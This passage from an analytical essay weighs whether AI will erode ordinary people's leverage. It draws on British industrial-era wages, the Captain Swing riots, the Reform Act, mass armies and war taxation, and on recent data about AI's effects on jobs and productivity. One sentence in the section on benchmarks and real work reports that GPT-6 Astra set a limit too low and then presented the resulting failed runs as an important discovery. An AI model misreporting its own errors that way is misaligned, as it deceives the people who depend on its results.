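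If the old pattern were breaking, the gap between American and Chinese models would widen with each generation, as the side with better AI researchers improved faster. The gap has not clearly widened, even though AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, but public models may not reflect the full difference. Small firms with no technical staff and firms in countries with few engineers would also reorganise their work as quickly as large firms, and Ding's link between training and adoption would weaken.

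The strongest sign would be faster productivity growth outside software. American output per hour grew at nearly 3% a year during the computer boom, the best decade in recent memory. If it grew at twice that rate for several years, in construction, transport and health care as well as in offices, AI would be spreading faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. If countries without access to the best models failed to keep up, the technological lead itself would be shifting power between states.

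## Whether machinery has moved power between classes

The leverage theory rests on the claim that ordinary people gained rights and income because the powerful needed them. If that is right, machines that changed whom the powerful needed should also have changed who had power. Nobody can measure power directly, so researchers have studied things that ought to change with it, such as pay, riots, votes and taxes. Much of the evidence comes from Britain, which industrialised first and kept unusually good records.

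### Pay and profit during the Industrial Revolution

Friedrich Engels, whose family part-owned a cotton firm in Manchester, wrote in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage-earners. Allen (2009) found in *Engels' pause* that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. The yearly return on capital went from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Between 1840 and 1900, however, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

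Allen argues that new techniques made capital more valuable at a time when Britain had too little of it. Owners earned high profits and reinvested much of them. By mid-century they had built up enough capital for wages to rise in line with output.

The formula for dividing income between workers and owners shows how this can happen. Suppose that workers start with two thirds of income, that s, the ease of replacing labour with capital, is 0.5, and that new techniques let each worker do what one and a half did before. If the country adds no machines, output per worker rises by 29%, but wages rise by only 10% and owners' income by 65%. If owners then invest until capital per worker has also risen by half, output and wages both end up 50% higher than at the start. This kind of pause in wage growth ends by itself, but only because the machines need operators. If s were above 1, further investment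 would lower the workers' share instead of restoring it.

The timing in Britain does not fit the idea that workers form parties because their wages fall behind output. Marx and Engels predicted in 1848 that wages would keep falling, just as British pay was beginning to catch up. British unions and socialists founded Labour's forerunner in 1900, after wages had risen faster than output for two generations.

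Allen calculated profits by subtracting wages and rents from national income, so any error in the wage or output figures carries over into profits. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the calculation with newer estimates of British output and found that wages, measured by what they cost employers, nearly kept pace with output per worker. He made a small correction to Allen's growth figure, because Allen's own sources imply that output per worker rose by 39%, not 46%. Changing how wages were adjusted for prices had a larger effect. Workers judge their pay by the price of what they buy, while employers compare it with the price of what they sell. Cotton cloth was becoming much cheaper, so a spinner's wage could buy little more bread and still cost the mill owner a growing quantity of cloth. Crafts argues that the employer's comparison is the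 right one for working out how the two sides divided income. On that basis, wages rose by 40% between 1770 and 1840, close to the 44% rise in output per worker. Measured by what they could buy, wages rose by 27%.

| Labour's share of British national income (%) | 1770 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 56.5 | 55.8 | 49.9 | 44.4 |
| Crafts | 61.0 | 55.8 | 60.7 | 60.2 |
| Clark | 58.4 | 57.7 | 62.4 | 65.1 |

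The last row comes from the economic historian Gregory Clark, whose more optimistic wage figures both Allen and Crafts decline to use. Crafts took Allen's figure for 1800 as his starting point, so their figures for that year necessarily match. Allen's is the only one of the three series in which workers lose much. Allen later used social tables, which writers of the time compiled to show how many families belonged to each class and what they earned, and estimated labour's share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846.

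Crafts and Allen agree that industrialists gained. In Crafts's figures, the share of profits in income rose from 17.2% in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, while the share of rent from land fell from 21.8% to 8.5%. By his account, the Industrial Revolution moved income from the old rich to the new rich, and workers' share stayed roughly the same. Britain now had a class of wealthy manufacturers with little say in Parliament.

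Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, attribute the slow growth in real wages to population growth. They estimate that English productivity grew by about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860, but over the same period a fast-growing population pushed wages down. Population growth rose from about 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% a year over the next half-century. Crafts calculates that under pre-industrial conditions the additional people would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820, but wages rose by 12%. If he is right, new techniques protected workers from a fall in living standards that earlier generations could not have escaped.

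There are reasons for caution about the population argument. The model uses the wages of unskilled builders (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2022, slides), and machines did not transform building as they did spinning. In *Discussion of "When did Growth Begin?"*, the political scientist James Robinson (2023) also asks whether it is anachronistic to assume competitive markets, in which an employer who pays too little loses workers to another. Parliament banned unions from 1799 to 1824, and until 1875 a worker who broke a contract could go to prison. Laws like these may have held wages down whatever the size of the population, and they show that employers had political power over workers well before factories were numerous.

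Steam did little to move power between classes before 1830. Britain then had only about 165,000 horsepower of steam engines, and Crafts estimates that steam added 0.02% a year to output per worker between 1800 and 1830, against 0.41% a year between 1850 and 1870. The early losers were people in particular trades, such as handloom weavers. Mechanical spinning made yarn cheap, which created a boom in weaving by hand, and the number of handloom weavers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. After the power loom arrived, their pay fell back to 75 pence by 1830, and only 43,000 handloom weavers remained by 1850. National averages don't show these losses, because the number of lower-middle-class families more than doubled over the same years.

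### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

When machines ruin one group of workers while the rest get by, that group may try to resist. English farm labourers are the best-studied case. In winter many of them relied on threshing for up to half their income. They beat grain out of its husks with a hand tool called a flail. A horse-driven threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to break the machines, and over the next two years more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities spread across 45 counties. Farmers received threatening letters from an invented avenger, Captain Swing.

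Historians had long disagreed about whether machines, poor harvests, cuts in poor relief or the loss of common land mattered most in causing the riots. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched 118,758 newspaper issues for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, usually because a farm that had one was for sale or to let. They added machines listed in government surveys of agriculture and compared the locations with those of riots across 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a known machine and 13.6% in those without one.

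This does not prove that machines caused the riots. Farmers may have avoided buying them where labourers were already restless, which would hide part of the effect, or a poor parish may have had both machines and riots for some other reason. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, meaning something that influenced where farmers bought machines but affected unrest only through them. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on Britain's heavy clay because it was hard to work. Parishes where all the soil was heavy had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and rioting was less than half as common. In the decades before 1830, heavy soil had made no difference to unrest.

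By this method, each additional machine produced about 6.5 additional riots, an estimate that looks far too high. It is inflated because advertisements reveal only a fraction of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had an advertisement that mentioned one. If the data miss about eight machines in nine, the effect of each actual machine is closer to 0.7 riots, which is still large given that the average parish had 0.3.

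The method would fail if wheat districts had a new reason to riot in 1830 unrelated to machines. The poor harvest of 1828–29 could be one, since a bad year for wheat would hurt wheat parishes most. Caprettini and Voth show that heavy and light parishes were alike in population density, poor relief and the share of people working on farms, which makes such an explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

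Labourers rioted less over machines where they could find other work nearby. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes into two halves by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the farther half. A labourer who could walk to a mill town and find work had less reason to risk being hanged. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because they rely on simple correlations, as the soil method does not work on half the parishes at a time.

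The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted. But the labourers were not entirely defeated. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for many years. People whose winter work had become unnecessary had forced farmers to keep paying for it. They had little bargaining power, since a farmer with a machine would hardly notice a strike in January, but they could set fire to his haystacks at night. That power did not depend on their being useful, so a theory based on usefulness leaves it out.

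### The Reform Act of 1832

Before 1832 at most 3% of the English population could vote, and large industrial cities such as Manchester had no members of Parliament (MPs) of their own. Landowners effectively chose the MPs for many small places. In November 1830, at the height of the riots, the Whigs, the party more open to reform, took office and promised to change this. On 22 March 1831 their bill passed a crucial stage in the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301. The government then called an election, which became in effect a referendum on reform, and won. After another year of conflict with the House of Lords, the bill became law in June 1832.

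Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites with a monopoly on power extend the vote when they fear a revolution. In their account, revolts are temporary. Rioters who have organised could perhaps bring down the regime this month, but they will soon have to go home. A frightened elite can offer them cheaper bread or higher wages, but everyone knows it can withdraw the offer once the danger has passed. The vote is much harder to take back, so extending it is the one promise the poor have reason to believe.

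Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, tested this with the same riots. Nearly all of them happened between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and voters in small market towns saw the fires themselves. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Each additional riot was associated with a 0.47 percentage point rise in the share of the constituency's seats that reformers won in 1831, after controlling for how the constituency had voted before. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away made no difference, and nearby riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which came before the worst of the violence.

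Reformers' share of English seats rose from 42.9% to 56.6% between the two elections. Aidt and Franck say the riots explain about half of the increase, but the rise they attribute to the riots, from 42.9% to 48.1%, is less than two fifths of it. Because the riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, Aidt and Franck also estimated each constituency's exposure from its walking time from Sevenoaks. This gave an effect about five times as large, enough to account for the whole increase. The larger estimate depends on the assumption that distance from Sevenoaks affected votes only through the riots, which is hard to guarantee because Sevenoaks is close to London. The result held when they checked for the influence of London and other large towns.

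In the later study *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) examined the vote that the bill survived by a majority of one. They compared how 466 English MPs voted with the number of people who had recently protested in each MP's county. Rural violence had no detectable effect, but 10,000 more participants in urban violence in a county made its MPs about 24 percentage points more likely to vote yes. When they considered violence, petitions and peaceful reform meetings together, only the petitions and meetings still mattered. Self-interest also mattered. MPs for the counties, where the bill created many new seats and gave landowners more voters they could influence, were 27 points more likely to support it than other MPs.

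Violence and peaceful protest often occurred in the same counties, so the data cannot separate them cleanly. The majority was one, so almost anything that moved a few MPs could also have decided the vote. Still, the two studies are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the voters of 1831 lived near the burning haystacks, while most MPs spent the winter in London and read about them. Aidt and Franck claim only that reform would not have happened in 1832 without the riots, not that the riots were its only cause or that it would never have happened without them.

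The result gives limited support to the idea that rioters win power for themselves. The new law gave the vote to men in towns who occupied property worth £10 a year and to various tenants in the counties, but not to the farm labourers who had rioted. The electorate grew to between 4% and 6% of the population. Aidt and Franck argue that the reform worked by satisfying middle-class critics who might otherwise have led the labourers in a revolution. If so, the labourers' violence frightened voters into giving power to the middle class. Two years later the reformed Parliament cut relief for the able-bodied poor and required many of those who needed it to enter workhouses.

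### Votes for organised workers

Another account of democracy gives more weight to organisation than to fear. In *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992), Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens compared the history of Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean. They argued that industry promotes democracy because it weakens landlords, who depend on cheap and obedient labour, and strengthens workers, whom factories and cities bring together. Workers could then form unions and parties and press for the vote year after year. The middle class often wanted the vote for itself but was less eager to extend it to others. Workers could seldom win alone, but in this account they wanted democracy more consistently than any other group.

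England's farm labourers had no union in 1830. Later British reforms fit the organisational account better. The Reform League called the meeting that led to the Hyde Park riots of 1866, and the next year Parliament gave the vote to many working men in towns. Farm labourers got the vote in 1884, more than fifty years after the Captain Swing riots and twelve years after they founded a national union.

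Belgium is a more direct test of whether workers could win political rights because their labour was needed. In April 1893 a general strike stopped mines and factories, and after about a week parliament gave a vote to nearly every man over 25, with additional votes for men with property or education. Workers struck again in 1902 for equal votes and lost. They got them in 1919, after the First World War. A strike could therefore win a large concession from a government, but not reliably.

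The two theories imply different things about a society that no longer needs most people's work. If fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, people would keep some leverage as long as they could riot and the state could not easily stop them. If organised labour was the main cause, the leverage came from factories that gathered people together and could not run without them, and it would shrink as their work became unnecessary. The British evidence does not settle which theory is right. The riots of 1830 helped the middle class, and organised workers did not win the vote until decades later, when governments had also begun to need millions of soldiers.

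### Railways and mass armies

Until the nineteenth century, an army that stayed in one place soon ate all the food within reach, and a force of a million men would have starved. Railways removed that limit by carrying food to the troops from farther away. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected data on the size of the armed forces of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000, covering 443 cases of one country at war in one year.

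| Century | Average forces in a year of war | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

They looked for changes at three dates, controlling for lasting differences between countries. After 1859, when France first used railways in a major campaign, the powers fielded about 2 million more men, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 points higher. After 1970, when accurate long-range cruise missiles were becoming practical, the share fell by about as much. They found no change after 1789, although many historians credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army by appealing to the nation. France did call up its people in 1793, but Napoleon soon returned to a system in which a rich man could pay a substitute.

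Onorato and colleagues also tested the technologies themselves and found that countries with more railway track mobilised more of their people, while countries with cruise missiles mobilised fewer. After they accounted for track and missiles, the dates no longer mattered. Governments planning for a large war might have built more track, which would reverse cause and effect, but other research suggests that such governments took control of their railways instead of building more.

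The date of 1859 is less certain than the role of railways. In the table, the share of people in uniform is no higher in the nineteenth century than in the seventeenth. The big increase came with the two world wars, so any date between 1859 and 1914 would probably produce a jump. Railways made such armies possible, but governments first fielded them when they were fighting for survival. The result for 1970 is weaker, as Onorato and colleagues admit, because the great powers fought few wars after that date. Nuclear weapons may also have made huge wars too dangerous to fight, with or without accurate missiles. From 2022 Russia and Ukraine each sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers into a war with heavy use of missiles and drones, so accurate weapons do not always make infantry unnecessary.

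Mass armies changed who had to serve. Most continental powers had long conscripted the poor while letting richer men avoid service. This began to change in the age of railways, when Austria (1868) and Russia (1874) made conscription universal. Britain and the United States made service universal from the start when they drafted men for the First World War, in 1916 and 1917. Onorato and colleagues note that governments that mobilise a large part of the population have often granted new rights to those who fight.

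Britain's 1918 voting law came close to an explicit exchange of votes for military service. Around two fifths of British men had lacked the vote before the war. The law gave it to all men aged 21 and over, and to those aged 19 and over who had served in the war, but barred most conscientious objectors from voting for five years. Women could vote only if they were over 30 and they or their husbands met a property qualification. Many of the women who had made shells for the army were too young to qualify.

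Other countries needed soldiers without giving them much power. Prussia made all men liable to serve from 1813, but until 1918 the voting system for its own parliament gave the richest taxpayers far more weight. Russia introduced universal conscription in 1874 and had no national parliament until 1906. In both countries, the old order fell when soldiers and sailors refused to obey orders in a war their country was losing or had lost. Conscription gave ordinary men power when their officers could no longer rely on them, which happened much less often than governments needed them to fight.

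### Taxing the rich for war

Taxes are another way to check whether people gained when governments needed them. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argue that mass warfare helped bring about high taxes on the rich, which are usually explained by poor people getting the vote and forming parties. When a government forces millions of poor men to risk their lives, its citizens can demand a comparable sacrifice from the rich. People at the time called this the conscription of wealth. In the United States the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918.

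Voting rights, rather than war, may have caused the increase. Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, tested both explanations using inheritance taxes over two centuries. They used difference-in-differences, comparing how taxes changed in countries that extended the vote or fought a mass war with how they changed over the same years in countries that did not. They found little evidence that extending the vote raised inheritance taxes and very strong evidence that mass mobilisation did.

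The economist Juliana Londoño Vélez independently reached a similar result for income tax. In a large sample of rich countries, she found that wars in which more than 2% of the population served made income tax considerably more progressive, and that the change outlasted the war. Her summary appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015).

In their later book, Scheve and Stasavage argue that tax rates on the rich depended on what people could persuade others was fair, according to The New Rambler's *Taxation as Compensation*. They reject the explanation that rates rose in great wars simply because governments needed money and the rich had more of it. The argument that everyone should pay the same rate favours the rich, while arguments about ability to pay favour higher taxes on them. The most effective argument for taxing the rich was that the state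 had treated them better than others and should make up for it. War gave people grounds for that argument, and support for taxing the rich faded as memories of the world wars did, according to EuropeNow's review, *Taxing the Rich*.

Two later studies limit the claim. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, argue that war sets the poor, who want compensation for conscription, against the rich, who expect to lose property and want lower taxes. Using data on up to 18 countries, they conclude that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where the elite lacked the economic resources to prevent it. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, objects that comparing national tax rates cannot show why they rose. He instead compares British districts that lost many men in the First World War with districts that lost few, since voters in the worst-hit districts should want higher taxes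 on the rich if sacrifice is the reason those taxes rose.

Scheve and Stasavage also connect their finding to weapons. According to Canadians for Tax Fairness's description of their book, governments that can fight with missiles and a small professional army no longer ask for mass sacrifice, so the argument for compensation is less persuasive. American history is consistent with this. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973 and cut its top rate of income tax from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988. But inflation, slow growth and changing ideas about taxation can also explain those cuts, and Britain, which had ended conscription in 1960, charged higher top rates in the 1970s than the United States did.

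### Whether power follows usefulness

Studies of war give the leverage theory its best support. Kulveit and colleagues, who think people get more power from being needed by their society than from elections, could fairly cite the inheritance tax result, which suggests that mass mobilization for war did more than the vote to raise taxes on the rich. But appeals to fair sacrifice have the most force where the people who made the sacrifice can vote, and in most of these countries they could by the end of the First World War. The vote and the need for soldiers probably worked together, and if so, treating them as competing explanations understates the effect of the vote.

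The step from usefulness to political rights is the weakest part of the argument, and none of the studies measures it directly. Onorato and colleagues explain the size of armies, not what soldiers received. Caprettini and Voth explain riots, and Aidt and Franck link the riots to an election that gave the rioters nothing. Prussia and Russia show that a state can depend on people for decades and give them little, while Belgium's two strikes show that the same tactic can work once and then fail. In these cases, being needed brought political rights only when people could withhold something the government needed at that moment and enough of them acted together to make the threat credible.

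There is also little evidence about whether people lose rights when they stop being useful. The argument that AI will end workers' leverage depends on this happening, but most of the history is about people gaining rights as they became more useful. The handloom weavers lost their trade, but hardly any of them had a vote to lose. The decline of mass armies comes closer to a test, because several rich democracies abolished conscription within living memory. None of them took the vote away from young men, including the United States, which had lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971 partly because it was sending men of that age to Vietnam. But young men could still work and pay taxes, so the end of the draft removed only one of the reasons to listen to them.

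## How much human work AI is replacing, and how fast

After conscription ended, governments still needed young men's work and taxes. AI would reduce governments' need for people far more if it took over most paid work, as Drago and Laine expect. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology depends on any such change taking decades. Economists now have about four years of data since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

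### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most closely watched evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. Software development and customer service are among the exposed occupations.

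Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (89 workers rather than 110 for every 100 in November 2022). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

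Firms produced this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. Base pay did not change. The losses were in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, judging by records of what users ask Anthropic's model Claude to do. Where people mostly use AI to help them work, employment was flat or rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the textbook knowledge a new graduate brings but makes experience more valuable.

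They do not claim that AI caused the gap, and they list good reasons for doubt. Employment in exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks after adjusting for education, which could mean that the market for graduates is weak for other reasons or that AI weakened it. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations and leave out firms founded after the period began.

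Other critics blame interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and hit firms that had been hiring fast. In a February 2026 reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accept that rates affected overall employment but find them a poor explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring. Their best evidence is that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

People aged 22 to 25 hold roughly one in twelve American jobs. If two fifths of those jobs are in occupations exposed to AI, a 19% shortfall in them comes to less than 1% of all jobs. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, it would be too small to show in national employment figures.

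### Studies that find no general effect

Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, ran several tests for job losses among workers of all ages exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite them as finding no widespread decline. Federal Reserve staff reached a similar conclusion in the summer of 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They describe the effects on the labour market as small and mixed, with some evidence of harm to early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and think most of the change is still to come.

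A Danish study has a stronger design because it records who used AI instead of inferring it from job titles. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They ruled out average effects larger than 1% on either. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when AI mostly answered questions and could not yet work unsupervised for hours.

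### Call centres

Customer service ought to be among the first jobs to go, because it is mostly talk and text. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2,859,000 customer service representatives in 2023 and more recently 2,753,000, a fall of nearly 4%, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine. Consultants quoted there think the true fall is closer to 10%. Between 30% and 45% of American call centre staff leave each year, so a company could shrink its workforce by a tenth in three or four months, with no mass layoffs and little press coverage, just by not replacing people who leave.

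Some of those jobs went abroad. Call-centre employment in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. The site, which promotes outsourcing, explains the growth with the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 observation that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found new uses for cheap power. Cheaper customer service might likewise lead companies to offer more of it. *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) also describes overseas hiring as still rising fast.

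These figures do not show whether the world has less of this work than before. The Philippines gained nearly a million jobs and the United States lost about 106,000, but the Philippine gain took nine years, and ChatGPT existed for only the last three.

### What building data centres adds to output

Estimates of AI's share of American economic growth in 2025 range from zero to 92%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026). Imports explain most of the disagreement. When an American company buys $100 of chips made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100. Statisticians subtract imports, so gross domestic product (GDP) does not change. The highest estimates count the investment without subtracting the imports.

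In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), an economist who advised Barack Obama, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the net effect of the AI boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, and Furman assumed that three quarters of this extra spending went on imports. In the model, it raised GDP by only about 0.3%. When he also included the rise in share prices, which makes shareholders more willing to spend, the total effect was to raise GDP by 0.6% and lower unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

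Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics gives a higher estimate in Mint's *The AI boom is transforming the American economy beyond recognition*, attributing about a third of recent American growth to AI investment and the stock market boom together. If the economy grew by about 5% over the period Furman covers, Furman's figure would be roughly an eighth of that growth.

Both estimates measure what companies and shareholders spend, which is a very poor measure of how much work the machines do. Building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP even if the centre then stands idle. Furman leaves productivity out of his simulation and calls the signs of gains so far "debatable and not large".

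### Productivity

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour would rise. A firm that makes the same amount with a third fewer people, for example, has raised output per worker by half. Productivity figures therefore provide an independent check on the employment studies.

American productivity growth has picked up, and economists disagree about why. Brynjolfsson said in February 2026 that a productivity "liftoff" had begun, after growth doubled in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He thinks the economy is following a J-curve. Firms first spend time and money on training and reorganisation, which statistics do not count as output, so measured productivity falls before it rises. Carollo and colleagues object that the pickup began mostly before generative AI had spread. This is a strong objection, though AI could still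 have contributed to the latest figures.

Reports from inside firms fit the cautious reading. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at typical American firms and found AI use "widespread but shallow". The executives believed AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller. They attributed the gains more to new products and extra demand than to lower costs, so their firms were mostly not using AI to do the same work with fewer people.

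The argument over future gains is about how many tasks AI will take over. Wells's *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (2026) quotes Daron Acemoglu, who finds it "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains". Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) assumes that within ten years companies will find it worthwhile to use AI for about 4.6% of the economy's tasks, by value, and that AI will cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade. The gain rises in proportion to the share of tasks, which Acemoglu took from studies of what AI could do in 2023. Wells also quotes Brynjolfsson, who expects "massive productivity gains".

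### Why test scores run ahead of real work

Models have improved so quickly that many tests that were hard for them in 2025 no longer are. They are also improving quickly at real work, but from a much lower base. The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers a total of $144,000 to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI result with the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* sets the standard as work a paying client would accept. The Decoder reports that the best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects at first and on 16.1% eight months later.

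AI scores far higher on self-contained tasks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate AI's attempts at over 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and collected more than 60,000 ratings. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70% in 2025. The researchers found that ability rose steadily across many kinds of work, with few sudden jumps in any one kind, so most workers should have some warning.

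In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks that Epoch's staff had done, and the agents failed all three. By October, Epoch had turned this into a regular evaluation, with tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The next month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including two newer ones. Fable 5.2 met about 82% of the criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

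A system that scores 82% on a benchmark may be able to replace much less than 82% of an employee's work. GPT-6 Astra once set a limit too low in a pilot experiment, so that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then reported the failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. A manager who has to catch mistakes like that may save little time. Errors also accumulate, so a system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Benchmarks don't show this because their makers prefer short questions that a computer can mark, and developers train models on similar ones, whereas real work often begins with finding out what the client wants.

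But leaving out tasks that AI can already do biases the evaluation in the other direction, toward understating AI's abilities. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar measurements of the company's own research. From March to October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing. But doubling a success rate in seven months is fairly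 fast progress, and Naam could still be right if benchmark scores are rising even faster.

### Use and effect

AI use has grown far faster than its effect on the economy. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled and that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than it did for any earlier transformative technology. But Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

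Heavy use is still confined to a few places, mainly AI companies. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, up 62% in a month. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, although it costs OpenAI less to supply. This is far more than the $10,000 digital employee that Drago and Laine imagine for 2030. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The researchers didn't actually have to give anything up, but their answers suggest that the people who know these tools best regard them as a substitute for colleagues.

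### What a shift in the labour share would look like

The ownership view predicts a large fall in the labour share, the portion of national income that goes to workers, which would appear in the national accounts. Suppose an insurer pays its claims staff $100 and replaces them with an AI service for $40. Wages fall by $100. The AI company spends some of the $40 on staff and electricity, and the rest covers chips and profit. The other $60 goes to the insurer's owners or, if competition is fierce, to customers through lower premiums. If the claims staff then find other work at the same pay, the labour share may hardly move. It falls for good only if many such people end up with lower-paid jobs or none.

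If AI were really replacing human work, the labour share would fall in many industries at once, output per hour would grow quickly, and the proportion of adults in work would fall. The labour share can also fall without any replacement, for example when a chip-maker's profits soar or, unless statisticians subtract depreciation, when data-centre equipment wears out faster. The American economic accounts have no line for AI, as *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) points out. The paper's indirect estimates link AI with a shift towards younger and less educated workers, the opposite of what the payroll records suggest.

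A faster shift in the labour share can be detected sooner. Recessions and other ordinary events might push the share about one percentage point above or below its trend in a typical year. If so, the slope of a straight line fitted to n years of data has a standard error of √(12 ÷ (n × (n² − 1))) points a year. Statisticians usually take a trend seriously once its slope is at least twice its standard error.

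| Fall in the labour share per year | Years of data needed to detect it | Years to fall from 67% to 39% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3 | 14 |
| 1 point | 4 | 28 |
| 0.5 points | 6 | 56 |
| 0.25 points | 10 | 112 |

The last column uses the fall that the labour-share formula gave for capital that easily replaces labour. These waits are minimums, because recessions last longer than a year and officials revise the figures. Finding the cause of a fall takes longer still. The American labour share fell by about five points between 2000 and 2016, and economists still argue over how much of that was due to technology, trade or the power of large firms. But on this arithmetic, a fall big enough to ruin most workers would be clear in the national accounts many years before it was complete, unless AI reduced the labour share by much more than two points a year.

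### Forecasts of human-level AI

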